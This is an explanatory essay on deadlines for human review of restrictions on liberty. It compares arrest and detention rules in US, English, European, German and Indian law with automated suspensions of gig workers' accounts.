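# Time limits for human review when automated systems restrict people's liberty

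## What a review deadline is and which restrictions need one

A review deadline is the latest time by which someone other than the original decision-maker must check a decision that restricts a person's liberty. The most familiar example comes from criminal procedure. After an arrest without a warrant, a US judge must ordinarily decide within 48 hours whether the police had good grounds, according to the Sandra Day O'Connor Institute's summary of *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin*. How soon a review must happen is now also a question for automated restrictions, which are limits on a person's movement, access or account that a computer system imposes, or that an official imposes because a system flagged the person. Examples include suspended courier accounts, frozen payments and police stops that follow a face-recognition match.

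A hypothetical case shows what a review deadline consists of. A driver delivers meals through an app that occasionally asks for a selfie to check that the account holder is the one working.

| When | What happens | Time since suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 19:40 | Software finds that the selfie does not match the photo on file and suspends the account | 0 |
| Saturday 08:10 | An email tells the driver about "identity concerns" | 12 h 30 min |
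| Sunday 15:00 | The driver finds the appeal form and sends it in with a copy of a licence | 43 h 20 min |
| Wednesday 14:15 | An employee opens the case, compares the photos and sees the same face | 114 h 35 min |
| Thursday 09:00 | The account works again | 133 h 20 min |

The driver lost the rest of Friday's shift and four more shifts, worth about $600 in total. Real cases can take much longer. WageIndicator's *Real stories of unfair deactivation* describes a courier, Steve McDougall, whose appeal took several months before Uber Eats took him back. In the meantime, he worked overtime for 70% of his previous income and had to negotiate a pause in his child support payments.

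Suppose the company in the invented case promised a human review within 72 hours. Whether it kept its promise depends on the trigger, the event that creates the duty to review. If the trigger is the suspension, the review was due on Monday at 19:40 and came almost 43 hours late. If it is the appeal, the review was due on Wednesday at 15:00 and finished 45 minutes early. The trigger is part of a wider set of rules, called the clock, that determine when time starts to count, what pauses it and what resets it.

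Wednesday's check counts as a review because an employee does it, not the software. Human rights law sets a stricter standard for the reviewer when the restriction is detention. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 35* (2014), which interprets the right to liberty in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, requires a reviewer who is independent, objective and impartial, and rules out public prosecutors. In earlier cases the Committee had also rejected review by an interior minister and by a superior military officer.

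The standard of review is the question the reviewer has to answer and how sure the reviewer has to be. The employee could ask whether the photos show the same person, or only whether the software ran according to its settings. An employee who asked only the second question might have left the driver out of work. US federal courts had a similar problem until 1867, when an Act of Congress allowed them to question whether a jailer's stated reasons for holding a prisoner were true.

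If the company was late, it faced no consequence. A lapse rule would have created one, because it ends a restriction automatically when no review has taken place by the deadline. Under such a rule, with a clock that ran from the suspension, the driver would have been back at work on Monday evening. If the employee had upheld the suspension, the driver would also have needed a set interval after which somebody must review it again, which the company's promise lacks.

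### First review, recurring review and maximum duration

The employee's check on Wednesday was a first review, which catches restrictions that were wrong from the start. A recurring review, held at set intervals while the restriction lasts, catches those that were justified at first but no longer are. The UN Human Rights Committee treats detention as unlawful once the circumstances that justified it have changed, and it regards any detention without periodic re-evaluation as arbitrary, except for fixed sentences imposed by a court. The interval can vary widely with the kind of detention. The Committee's cases include a two-week cycle for a man awaiting extradition and a yearly one for prisoners whom New Zealand kept in preventive detention after conviction.

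A maximum duration ends the restriction whatever the reviewers think, which guards against a reviewer who approves every extension. For security detention, where a state holds someone as a threat without planning to prosecute, the Committee wants both regular review and a limit on total length. The Committee also sets a limit for people awaiting trial, who should go free once they have been in custody for as long as the longest sentence they could receive.

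None of these can replace the others. If there is a maximum duration but no quick first review, an innocent person may serve the whole term. In *Barry v. Barchi* (1979), a US state had suspended a racehorse trainer's licence for 15 days after a drug test on a horse. The Supreme Court held the scheme unconstitutional because the trainer was as likely as not to serve the full penalty before any hearing. A maximum duration may also encourage authorities to impose a different restriction when the first one expires. When the maximum period of remand detention ran out for an Italian suspect named Guzzardi, the authorities moved him to compulsory residence on a small island, according to the Estonian human rights guide inimoigustegiid.ee.

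### Before or after, asked or unasked

The surest protection would be prior approval, in which an independent person agrees to the restriction before it takes effect. The US Supreme Court considered this for arrests in *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975) and rejected it as a general requirement, since waiting for a magistrate would be an "intolerable handicap" for the police. An officer's assessment on the spot is therefore enough for an arrest and a brief detention, but only because of the emergency. Once the suspect is in custody, there is no longer a danger of escape or further crimes while a magistrate reads the evidence, so the reasons for skipping the magistrate "evaporate". Meanwhile the detainee's need for a neutral decision grows, because someone who is confined can lose a job, an income and family ties. This is the basic argument for later review, which has to come soon because the justification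 for acting without independent approval lasts only hours.

The Court extended this reasoning from arrests to jobs in *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988). The corporation, which insures US bank deposits, had suspended a bank president without a prior hearing after a grand jury indicted him for making false statements. The justices accepted this because depositors needed fast protection and the grand jury's finding gave substantial assurance that the suspension was not baseless. Automated restrictions can often meet the first condition. For example, it makes sense to lock an account before investigating if a stranger seems to have taken it over. The second condition is harder to meet when no person has reviewed the case.

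Later review can happen with or without a request. The classic review on request is habeas corpus, a court order that obliges a jailer to bring a prisoner before a judge and justify the detention. If the jailer cannot show lawful authority, the judge orders release. The UN Human Rights Committee extends this right to every kind of official detention, including in psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres, and says it applies from the moment of arrest. The court must have the power to free the person and must decide without delay. But the prisoner, or someone acting for them, still has to ask for the review. People whom the state holds on a criminal charge therefore have a further safeguard, which is that the authorities must bring them promptly before a judge even if they do not or cannot ask.

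Florida before *Gerstein* shows why a right to ask for review may not be enough. Prosecutors could charge most crimes by filing a document called an information. The state's courts had held that this filing took away the suspect's right to a preliminary hearing, and that habeas corpus was not available either, except perhaps in unusual circumstances. The remaining options were arraignment, which often came a month or more after arrest, and a statute that permitted a hearing after 30 days.

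Review without a request takes up reviewers' time on people who would not have objected. Review on request avoids this but misses anyone who does not know about the procedure, cannot use it or has given up. The invented driver needed until Sunday afternoon just to find the form. In Chicago, several drivers whom Uber had removed got their accounts back only after they took their complaints to a television station's investigative team, according to ABC7 Chicago's *More Chicago-area rideshare drivers reinstated after investigation into deactivation complaints* (2026). This was also review on request, but that route is open only to people whose story interests a newsroom.

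### Losing liberty and having it restricted

The legal guarantees for detainees protect liberty in a narrow sense, which the Committee describes as freedom from confinement of the body, "not a general freedom of action". House arrest and involuntary hospitalisation count as confinement, but milder limits on where someone may go usually do not.

European judges treat the difference between depriving people of liberty and restricting it as one of degree. *The notion of deprivation of liberty*, the European Court of Human Rights' guide to its case law, lists the relevant factors as the type of measure, its duration, its effects and how officials carry it out. The standard example is Guzzardi, who was never in a cell on the island where he had to live. He could not leave his dwelling between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. without first notifying the authorities, and he had to report to them twice a day,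 for more than sixteen months, according to the judgment's text in the case-law database of IHRDA, an African human rights institute. The Court accepted that none of these conditions would have been enough alone, but found that together they amounted to a deprivation of liberty.

Duration alone rarely determines whether a restriction is a deprivation of liberty. The Court found that less than two hours in a Turkish police station was a deprivation of liberty, but that more than seven hours inside a London police cordon was not, because the police were containing a dangerous crowd and kept trying to let people out. In a case that was in effect an automated restriction, border officials in Azerbaijan kept a traveller in a separate room for several hours after a database flagged his name. The Court found no deprivation of liberty because the officials had taken only the time that the formalities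 required. It did find one in the case of Garry Kasparov, who was held at a Russian airport for five hours, far longer than the formalities required.

In 2014, British judges tried to set a sharper test in *Cheshire West*, holding that a person who is under continuous supervision and control, and not free to leave, has lost their liberty. The UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026) overruled that decision in June 2026 and went back to weighing all the circumstances, with a prison cell as the comparison for hard cases. Loss of liberty differs from lesser restrictions in degree, but Article 5 of the European Convention entitles people to a speedy decision by a court if they have lost their liberty and offers them nothing if they have not.

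### How an account suspension compares with an arrest

Suspending someone's account falls far short of detaining them. The case for giving a suspension a review deadline therefore has to rest on what it has in common with detention, not on the claim that it is a minor form of detention.

Arrests and automated restrictions both happen quickly and on little evidence. An officer acts on what is visible at the scene, and a system acts on a score or a pattern. Afterward, the party that acted has little reason to go back and check. According to the US Supreme Court, people who made arrests under the common law took their prisoners to a justice of the peace mainly out of self-interest, because they risked a penalty if a real offender escaped and liability for false imprisonment if the prisoner was innocent. A delivery platform faces a risk like the first, since a dangerous driver can hurt a customer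 and the company's reputation. It risks much less by shutting out a good driver, because another one usually takes the order.

Limited evidence suggests that such mistakes are common. Human Rights Watch (2025) surveyed platform workers in Texas, 127 of them according to People's World's *Uber and other ‘platform’ corporations hide their exploitation of workers*. Forty had lost access to a platform at some point, and nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Human Rights Watch (2025) takes this to suggest a high rate of error. That is a fair reading, but it rests on self-reports from fewer than twenty people in one state. The survey also doesn't show how many of the other cases were wrongful restrictions, meaning ones that a competent reviewer with the full facts would have lifted, because workers who weren't cleared may never have had a proper review.

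Police detention and account suspension also differ in severity and volume. Detainees are brought before a judge quickly partly because long police custody raises the risk of ill-treatment, which a suspended driver does not face. Each arrest takes up an officer's time, whereas an automated system with one badly set threshold can suspend any number of accounts in a night. That volume makes individual review harder to staff, but a reviewer who spots the fault in one case may be able to correct all of them.

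Mistakes about accounts are usually easier to undo than mistakes about detention. A company can restore access in moments, suspend the account again if new evidence turns up, and repay lost earnings, but nobody can give back a week in jail. Payments are an exception, because money that a bank releases to a fraudster may be gone for good.

Private bodies hold much of the power to impose these restrictions, but the constitutional rules in *Gerstein* and *Mallen* bind only governments. The UN Human Rights Committee considers that states remain responsible when they authorise private bodies to detain people, but closing a worker's account is not detention. Workers who lose their accounts therefore depend on contracts and newer legislation, such as the EU's rules for platform work. Human Rights Watch (2026) wants a planned international labour treaty to guarantee accessible ways of challenging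 automated decisions, including deactivations.

*Mallen* offers a workable test for which restrictions need a deadline, even outside the public sector. The US Supreme Court judged how long a review may wait by considering the importance of the private interest, the harm delay does to that interest, the reason for the delay, and the likelihood that the interim decision was mistaken. It allowed up to 90 days for the bank president, largely because a grand jury had already examined the accusation. The Court also warned against rushing a review, because an agency that is in doubt may just leave a suspension in place.

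A restriction needs a review deadline when it does continuing harm, the person cannot lift it alone, and nobody independent has yet examined the grounds. The hypothetical driver needs a much shorter deadline than the banker because the driver loses income with every shift and no independent person has looked at the match. A login block that the user can clear with a new password does not need a deadline, and neither does a ten-minute lockout, which will end before any reviewer could open the file.

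## How legal systems chose the number of hours or days

Legal deadlines for reviewing a detention range from 24 hours to several days. The people who chose these numbers rarely explained how they calculated them, but they gave some reasons in statutes, judgments and one unusually frank courtroom argument. For anyone setting a deadline today, the reasons are more useful than the numbers, because some numbers rest on reasons that are out of date or that make sense only for a jail.

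### England's 3, 10 and 20 days

By the 1670s prisoners in England could ask for a writ of habeas corpus, but jailers ignored it. Parliament complained in the opening lines of the *Habeas Corpus Act 1679* of "great delayes" by sheriffs and jailers, who ignored the first writ and waited for a second, a third "and sometimes more", while people with a right to bail stayed in prison.

Parliament responded by setting deadlines that depended on distance. A jailer who received the writ had three days to bring the prisoner to court and state the true cause of the detention. He had ten days if the court was more than 20 miles away, and twenty if it was more than 100 miles away. The prisoner paid for the trip, at up to twelve pence a mile. Distance explains why the limit varied, but probably not the exact figures, which are round and fairly generous. A jailer 100 miles from the court could meet the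 ten-day deadline by travelling ten miles a day.

The rest of the Act dealt with other ways of stalling. Courts sat only during terms, so Parliament let prisoners apply to a single judge between terms, and that judge normally had two days after seeing the prisoner to grant bail. Jailers had six hours to hand over a copy of the warrant. A jailer who missed a deadline owed the prisoner £100 the first time, and the second time he owed £200 and lost his post. A judge who wrongly refused the writ between terms owed £500. Parliament also banned sending prisoners to Scotland, Ireland, the Channel Islands, Tangier or anywhere else overseas.

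In 1679 Parliament limited how long a jailer could take to answer a writ from a judge. The time ran only from when the jailer received the writ, so no deadline applied if the prisoner never asked for one. The limit also excluded anyone whose warrant plainly named treason or felony. The common law set no fixed time for bringing an arrested person before a magistrate, requiring only that the person making the arrest do so "as soon as he reasonably can".

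### How Riverside County got 48 hours

In *Gerstein v. Pugh* (1975), the US Supreme Court required a judicial officer to decide "promptly" after an arrest without a warrant whether there was probable cause, meaning reasonable grounds to suspect the person of a crime. The court did not set a limit in hours or days.

Lower courts then set their own time limits. Taylor (1992), in *Criminal Procedure—Probable Cause—A Bright-Line Time Limit*, described how widely these limits varied. A federal court in Washington, D.C., thought that processing an arrest should normally take no more than an hour and a half, and that the police should not delay the hearing to take fingerprints or photographs. Courts ruling on Houston and Palo Alto allowed 24 hours. The appeals court that covers New York accepted 72 hours, partly because the city made so many arrests.

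The case that settled the question came from Riverside County in southern California, where police arrested Donald Lee McLaughlin without a warrant in August 1987. He spent five days in the county jail without seeing a judge and was released without charges. The county reviewed whether police had probable cause for an arrest at arraignment, the hearing at which a suspect formally faces the charges. California law allowed two days for that but did not count weekends or holidays, so a person arrested late in the week could wait five days, or as long as seven over Thanksgiving. A federal district judge ordered the county to decide on probable cause within 36 hours, and the appeals court agreed.

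In *County of Riverside v. McLaughlin* (1991), the US Supreme Court voted five to four to replace a lower court's 36-hour limit for judicial review of warrantless arrests with a 48-hour one. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, was reluctant to read a specific time limit into the Constitution. But the earlier requirement that review be "prompt" had led to many lawsuits, which put federal judges in charge of local jail routines, and counties needed to know what they could lawfully do.

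The limit is as long as it is largely because O'Connor also held that a county may combine the probable-cause decision with an early hearing, such as an arraignment or a bail hearing. A combined hearing takes longer to prepare because officials have to review records, draft charges, arrange for a lawyer and work out bail.

The 48-hour limit determines who has the burden of proof. If the decision comes within 48 hours, the detainee can still win by proving that the delay was unreasonable, for example because the police were looking for evidence to justify the arrest after the fact. After 48 hours, the government has to prove an emergency or some other extraordinary circumstance, and neither a weekend nor the difficulty of combining hearings counts as one. Riverside County could therefore keep its combined hearing but could no longer exclude weekends from the time limit.

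### Where the 36 hours had come from

The transcript of the oral argument in the US Supreme Court case *County of Riverside v. Donald Lee McLaughlin* (1991) shows that these figures were based on little measurement. Dan Stormer, the detainees' lawyer, told the justices that booking a suspect and finishing the police paperwork took about 24 hours. The district judge had then added "a 12-hour cushion", making 36 hours. That figure had first appeared in a suit against Orange County, which Stormer's side had brought before the same judge and later settled.

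Timothy Coates, the county's lawyer, conceded that a check on probable cause alone might take no more than 24 hours in the average case. But he objected that a full arraignment could not happen that fast, and usually not within 36 hours either. He argued that a separate early check would pull judges away to hear a handful of people and delay everyone else's case.

One of the justices asked why the county did not let detainees choose between a quick check and a better hearing up to seven days later. Coates replied that they would have to choose without a lawyer, and that most people waive the check anyway. The justice answered that offering it to the few who want it would then hardly burden the state. Another question was about how delay affects the review. If the police have no grounds on the day of the arrest but find some by the seventh day, a judge who looks only then will approve the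 detention and may not catch that the person was jailed for six days without grounds.

O'Connor rejected a 24-hour limit. She reasoned that the appeals court had found that Riverside needed 36 hours to process an arrest, so a shorter limit would force the county to hire more police and magistrates. She seems to have misread the appeals court, which, as Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out in his dissent, had said only that 36 hours was "ample". According to the district attorney's own brief, nearly 90 percent of cases took 24 hours or less. Coates's concession supports the same conclusion.

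### The argument for 24 hours

Scalia separated the question of what the police may do before the review from the question of how long those things take. He thought the common law clearly answered the first. The only good reason for delay was the need to reach a magistrate, with some tolerance for booking the suspect, and saving the state a second hearing did not qualify. He treated the second question as practical, writing that how soon a suspect can see a magistrate is a function "of helicopters and telephones".

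Setting aside combined hearings, Scalia thought a court could determine how much time was needed, and nearly all the courts that had tried had arrived at 24 hours. He cited a 1989 count in which eight states explicitly required a first appearance within 24 hours and only seven explicitly allowed longer. The American Bar Association had recently recommended six hours, except at night. New York and Alaska both had 24-hour rules, so he doubted that crowds or distance could justify more. He could not work out how the majority had calculated 48 hours. As far as he could tell, they had decided that such a wait was "not so bad" for an innocent person.

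This argument is better than the majority's, but the existence of a 24-hour rule in New York does not prove that New York met it. Scalia himself said he would have liked more data and a second round of argument on the number of hours alone.

A court order in the Palo Alto case required Santa Clara County, California, to complete judicial checks of arrests within 24 hours. *In the Wake of the McLaughlin Decision* (Rowe, 1991) describes a procedure that gave everyone arrested for a felony without a warrant a check within that time, and often within 8 or 12 hours. The county's 80 judges took turns on duty at night and on weekends. According to Stormer, they worked by fax and telephone.

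Orange County sent one lawyer to the jail as a hearing officer. Stormer told the justices that this officer had handled 14,557 cases in a year, about 40 a day, and had found in 1989 that 9.1 percent of the people arrested could go free because the police papers did not show probable cause. These figures come from an advocate, though Coates did not contest them in his reply. If they are right, about one detainee in eleven had nothing to gain from waiting for a better hearing.

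Both counties made the review fast by limiting it to someone reading the file without the detainee present. Taylor warned that such a check could become routine, with judges rubber-stamping whatever the prosecutor sent them. That may have happened in some places, but an officer who rejects one file in eleven is not approving them automatically. Santa Clara is probably the most useful precedent for how fast a first review can be, because it is a large jurisdiction that completed in half a day a review that Riverside said it could not combine with an arraignment within 36 hours.

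### Europe's four days, Germany's calendar and India's journey time

The European Convention on Human Rights also says "promptly". In 1966 the European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints before they reached the Court, interpreted the word in a case against the Netherlands. It thought states deserved some leeway and accepted a maximum of four days. According to a later opinion on the legal database Lexploria, lawyers had since read "promptly" as meaning within four days.

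In *Brogan and Others v. the United Kingdom* (1988), the British authorities had held four terrorism suspects under a law that required a minister's approval, but not a judge's, to detain them beyond 48 hours. The detentions lasted from four days and six hours to more than six and a half days. The Commission extended its own limit slightly because of the terrorist threat. It accepted the two detentions of less than four and a half days and rejected the two longer ones, according to a separate opinion on Lexploria. The Court rejected all four, finding even four days and six hours too long, according to Law and Pluralism's summary of the case.

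In that ruling, the Court found the detention too long but did not say what length would be acceptable. Judge Evans, in a partial dissent, pointed out that "promptly" had never meant "immediately" and that the Court had promised to look at the special features of each case. Other dissenters wanted to weigh the detainees' rights against those of a population "seriously threatened by terrorist activity". A government that finds a deadline unworkable may also suspend the rule instead of acting faster. After the ruling, the British government did not speed up its practice for terrorism suspects. It lodged a derogation, a formal notice that it was suspending part of the Convention because of an emergency, and the European Court of Human Rights upheld it in *Case of Brannigan and McBride v. the United Kingdom* (1993).

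Germany and India set their time limits in their constitutions. Under Article 104 of Germany's Basic Law, the police may not hold anyone on their own authority beyond the end of the day after the arrest. The limit therefore ranges from just over 24 hours for someone arrested shortly before midnight to almost 48 hours for someone arrested shortly after. This variation is arbitrary, but the date of the arrest is enough to tell whether the police have missed the deadline.

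Article 22 of India's constitution gives the police 24 hours, plus the time needed for the journey, to bring an arrested person before a magistrate, except in cases of preventive detention. England's Habeas Corpus Act of 1679 also allowed for travel, but it gave every jailer between 20 and 100 miles away the same ten days, regardless of how long the journey took.

The UN Human Rights Committee, in its general comment on liberty, chose the same figure as the United States, 48 hours. It considers this ordinarily enough time to transport a detainee and prepare for the hearing.

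### First appearances in the US states

The 48 hours in *McLaughlin* apply only to the decision on probable cause, which a judge can make from written documents. Each state has its own rule on when a detainee must first appear in court. Metzger, Hoeffel and colleagues (2021) collected these rules in *Ending Injustice* for the Deason Center, a criminal justice research centre at Southern Methodist University in Texas, and found 33 states with no firm deadline. They count twelve states with deadlines of two to seven days in the text but list thirteen in the notes, which is the number needed for their state counts to total fifty.

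| Rule for the first appearance | States in the 1989 count that Scalia cited | States in the survey by Metzger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours or less | 8 | 4 |
| A stated limit longer than 24 hours | 7 | 13 |
| No number, e.g. "without unnecessary delay" | 29 | 33 |

The comparison suggests that states have moved away from 24 hours, but it does not prove this, because the earlier count covers 44 states and the researchers may have sorted doubtful cases differently. Missouri fits the pattern, with a limit of 20 hours in Taylor's list and a place in the two-to-seven-day group three decades later.

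Alaska, one of Scalia's two examples, had a 24-hour limit. In 2010 a bill proposed raising it to 48 hours. According to the accompanying explanation, published by the Alaska Legislature, many states and federal law used that figure. But the federal rule on first appearances gives no number and only prohibits unnecessary delay. The drafters were probably thinking of *McLaughlin*, which concerns a different decision and sets the longest delay the Constitution allows.

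In *Supreme Court Order No. 1739*, the Alaska Supreme Court changed its rule for the "sole reason" that the legislature had ordered it, and pointed out that another statute still set the limit at 24 hours. By 2019 that statute required a hearing within 24 hours, or within 48 if there were compelling circumstances, according to LegalFix's *Sec. 12.25.150. Rights of prisoner after arrest* (2019). A late report from the pretrial services officer did not count as compelling.

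Campaigners for faster hearings also disagree about the number of hours. Metzger and colleagues want a first appearance within 24 hours in every state. The Bail Project, an advocacy group, asks for 48 hours in *Why people sit in jail for days before their first bail hearing* and cites Colorado as a model, where a 2021 law requires bond hearings within 48 hours of booking. A 48-hour limit would be a large improvement in states with no fixed limit.

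### What the numbers are made of

Travel time is the oldest reason and has lost the most relevance. It still matters where the police have to drive a suspect to a distant court, but Santa Clara had already eliminated it from its review by using a fax machine. It does not matter for a suspended account, because the reviewer can open the file immediately.

How long paperwork takes depends on which documents have to be ready first. The Washington court arrived at an hour and a half by letting the police finish the forms later. Riverside needed two court days because it wanted the charges, the lawyer and the bail ready as well. These estimates cover different tasks, so the longer one doesn't mean that Riverside was simply slower. Anyone setting a deadline has to decide what the reviewer needs to see before asking how long it takes to prepare. In the case of the delivery driver whose selfie failed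 to match, the reviewer needed only two photographs, which were already on file.

Hearings are often delayed because no judge is available, but that does not justify the delay. Metzger and colleagues recount that Jessica Jauch spent 90 days in a Mississippi jail before her first appearance, because state law let the hearing wait for the next term of court and the court in Choctaw County met only four times a year. The rule in *Gerstein* did not help her because a grand jury had already indicted her. When a lawyer finally watched the surveillance video, it showed her borrowing $40, and the prosecutor dropped the case. Scalia imagined California authorising a single magistrate for the entire state, so that every decision took a year. A year's wait would not be prompt just because the magistrate was busy. The state chooses how many reviewers to employ and when they work, so their absence alone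 should not set the limit. Clark County, Nevada, addressed this problem by creating a court just for first appearances, as the Safety and Justice Challenge's *Creating an Initial Appearance Court in Clark County, Nevada* (2026) describes.

Judges want a deadline because detention harms the detainee, but that harm has little influence on the length they choose. None of the opinions in *McLaughlin* estimates how many people would keep their jobs after one day in jail but lose them after two, which is surely the most useful fact for choosing between 24 hours and 48. The justices cited harm as a reason to keep the limit short, but they based the number on the usual practices of police stations and courts.

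Judges and lawmakers also copied existing numbers. The district judge in Riverside reused a figure from Orange County, the European Commission's four days became a definition, and Alaska borrowed 48 hours from a rule about something else. Even the sources they copied could be unclear. In *McLaughlin*, Coates cited the American Law Institute's model code as allowing 72 hours, while Scalia cited it in support of 24. They may have had different hearings in mind. Copying a deadline saves argument and gives some assurance that others have been able to work with it. But it also carries over assumptions about distance, staffing and paperwork that may be false in the new setting, and by then nobody may remember what they were.

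### A fixed number or "promptly"

The best evidence for fixed numbers comes from the United States between 1975 and 1991, when there was no fixed number and courts interpreted "promptly" as anything from an hour and a half to three days. Detainees had to sue county by county to find out what it meant. Even Justice Scalia, who distrusted the majority's figure, agreed that there had to be an outer limit, because otherwise a state could make its delays reasonable by adopting slow procedures. A fixed number also lets detainees and jailers see that a review is late without asking a court.

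A fixed number can also change behaviour. According to Taylor, most jurisdictions that had a limit before 1991 did not count weekends or holidays towards it. After that year's ruling, some jurisdictions, including the city of Conway in Arkansas, added Sunday sessions for people arrested on Friday nights, which the earlier standard of "promptly" had not led them to do in sixteen years.

The argument for a flexible standard is that a fixed limit has to suit every case. A limit long enough for the hardest cases is too long for the easy ones, which are usually the majority. If the limit is short enough for the easy cases, authorities with a hard case will break it or exempt themselves from it, as the British government did. A short limit also risks hasty reviews, which worried the US Supreme Court in *Mallen*.

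A more serious worry is that a ceiling becomes the normal waiting time. Taylor expected this almost as soon as the justices had ruled. Counties that had checked arrests separately, within a day, could now combine the check with a later hearing, and people who would have gone home after one day might be held for two. Taylor had no data on what counties did next, but Riverside's record supported this worry. The Supreme Court noted that arraignments there usually took place on the last possible day. Stormer told the justices about a county study in which 16 of 46 people arrested for felonies were released without seeing a judge, and the practice was to release such people at about five in the afternoon of the last permitted day. Californian law already required the county to avoid unnecessary delay within its two-day limit, but that flexible standard had not been enough to prevent these waits.

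Santa Clara had a ceiling of 24 hours but often finished in 8 or 12. This was probably because it treated the check as a separate job, with somebody on duty to do it at any hour, rather than because its judges were more conscientious than Riverside's. In Riverside, the check had to wait for a hearing that the county scheduled around the deadline. If so, reviews drift towards the ceiling more because they are tied to a slower event than because a ceiling exists. The American compromise of 48 hours allows counties to tie reviews to slower events. A detainee who waits 47 hours for a check that a duty judge could have made in 8 has to prove that the county had no good reason for the other 39.

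## When the clock starts, stops and restarts, and how officials exploit it

A 24-hour limit on detention can expire after a day or after several months, depending on what starts and pauses the clock. In England and Wales, the 1984 Act that governs how long police may hold a suspect before charge has unusually detailed rules on both. It combines a first review, recurring reviews, a maximum duration and a lapse rule, and an official inspectorate checks how police stations apply it.

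### One suspect, two clocks

One clock limits the detention itself. Under the *Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984*, it normally starts when the suspect arrives at the first police station, not on arrest. For someone who comes to the station voluntarily, it starts when officers arrest them there. If one police force arrests a person for another, the clock starts when the person reaches a station in the second force's area or 24 hours after the arrest, whichever is sooner, provided that nobody has questioned them about the offence before the transfer. A suspect can therefore spend most of a day in custody before the clock starts.

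A second clock, for reviews, starts a little later, when the custody officer, who runs the cells and takes no part in the investigation, authorises the detention. The first review is due within six hours of that, and each later one within nine hours of the one before. Until the police charge the suspect, the reviewer must be an officer of at least the rank of inspector who has had no direct part in the investigation. The reviewer must give the suspect or their solicitor a chance to comment before deciding whether there are still grounds for detention.

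Both starting points leave some time uncounted. In 2025 staff at the British Transport Police's custody suite in London told HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, that vans sometimes took more than an hour to get from the road into the secure area. They thought the time between arrival and authorisation was often longer than the force's data showed. Under the Act, the clock starts when a person "arrives" at the station, but the section that sets the limit does not settle whether someone in a queuing van has arrived.

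After 24 hours on the detention clock, the police must charge or release the suspect unless the limit has been extended. Under *Part IV Detention* of the Act, a superintendent can extend it to 36 hours, but only if the offence is indictable (serious enough for a Crown Court trial), the detention is necessary to obtain or preserve evidence, and the police are investigating diligently. Any further extension needs a warrant from magistrates, who can grant up to 36 hours and then extend the warrant, but not past 96 hours on the clock.

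Here is how this would work for an invented suspect whom the police hold for as long as the Act permits.

| When | What happens | Detention clock |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 22:20 | Police arrest a man in the street on suspicion of burglary | Not started |
| Monday 23:10 | He arrives at the police station | 0 h |
| Monday 23:55 | The custody officer authorises his detention, which starts the review clock | 45 min |
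| Tuesday 04:50 | A police inspector carries out the first review while he is asleep | 5 h 40 min |
| Tuesday 13:30 | Second review | 14 h 20 min |
| Tuesday 21:40 | A superintendent extends the limit to 36 hours | 22 h 30 min |
| Tuesday 22:20 | Third review | 23 h 10 min |
| Wednesday 07:10 | Fourth review | 32 h |
| Wednesday 10:20 | Magistrates issue a 36-hour warrant | 35 h 10 min |
| Thursday 15:00 | Magistrates extend the warrant to the 96-hour ceiling | 63 h 50 min |
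| Friday 23:10 | The police must charge him or let him go | 96 h |

Reviews continue while the warrant is in force, so police inspectors should have reviewed the case at least eleven times by Friday night. But nobody outside the police looks at it until Wednesday morning, 36 hours after the arrest.

Police hold few suspects for this long. The Home Office's *Police custody and pre-charge bail, year ending March 2025* (2026) records 938,050 detentions that year. The 33 forces with complete data for two years held 4,088 people for more than 24 hours and then released them without charge, 12 percent more than the year before. That figure excludes people who were charged after being held that long, so it understates how often police use the extensions.

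Nights and weekends count towards the limit, unlike in Riverside County before 1991. Sleep counts too, although the police must normally let a suspect rest for eight continuous hours in every 24. Time in hospital and travelling there and back does not count, unless officers use it to question the suspect. If the burglary suspect had spent three hours in hospital on Tuesday afternoon, every remaining deadline would have been three hours later.

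The Act deals quite well with late reviews. A reviewer may postpone a review if doing it on time is not practicable, if it would interrupt questioning in a way that harms the investigation, or if no reviewer is readily available. The reviewer must then record the reason and do the review as soon as practicable. A postponement does not push back the reviews that follow, so the police cannot gain time by delaying each one a little. However, allowing postponement when no reviewer is available weakens the deadline considerably, because the police decide how many reviewers there are.

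### Early reviews, sleeping reviews and missing records

The burglary suspect's first review was due at 05:55 on Tuesday. In London, no custody inspector would have been on duty to conduct it, because none work between 5 and 7 in the morning. HMICFRS's *Report on an inspection visit to police custody suites in the Metropolitan Police Service* (2025) found that reviews due in those hours take place early or late, contrary to the code of practice that accompanies the Act.

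An early review brings the next one forward, but it gives the reviewer less to go on, since an investigation that looked diligent after one hour may have stalled by the sixth. The superintendent also has to wait for the second review before extending the limit, so two early reviews would end that wait sooner. In 2024 the Avon and Somerset force acknowledged that inspectors had told it in person that its reviews were too early, and it changed the practice during their visit (Jacques, 2024, *Positive practices in custody provision but some 'areas of concern', says HMICFRS*). The force did not say how many reviews it had done early, or how early they were.

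Some early reviews are good practice. *PACE Code C 2023* (2023), the code of practice for police custody, allows a reviewer to let a suspect sleep through a review. But if the suspect is likely to be asleep at the latest time a review can happen, the reviewer should hold it earlier where possible so that the suspect can comment. An inspector following this advice might have seen the burglary suspect soon after midnight. If a review happens while a suspect is asleep, an officer must tell them the decision and the reason as soon as practicable after they wake.

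The most useful figures come from Cambridgeshire in April 2024. HMICFRS's *Report on an inspection visit to police custody suites in Cambridgeshire Constabulary* found that in 43 of 100 sampled custody records, the review took place while the detainee was asleep. Many of those reviews were probably legitimate, because a six-hour deadline after an evening arrest falls in the middle of the night. Others took place in the daytime, and some records showed the detainee awake around the time of the supposed sleeping review. HMICFRS did not count these cases, although they matter most, because a detainee treated as asleep has no chance to object. Officers also rarely told detainees afterwards that a review had taken place.

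HMICFRS also found 13 Cambridgeshire cases with no record of a first review, including cases of children and vulnerable adults. Some of these detainees had been in custody for hours after the review was due. HMICFRS did not say how many cases it had checked. According to the *Evaluation of the HMICFRS joint custody inspection programme*, a 2022 study by the consultancy Cordis Bright, inspections use both a random sample of records and about 40 detailed audits that include children, vulnerable people and people on whom officers used force. Thirteen out of 40 audited cases would be a much worse rate than 13 out of 100 random records, but it would reveal less about the typical detainee. Some of the reviews may also have taken place without being recorded.

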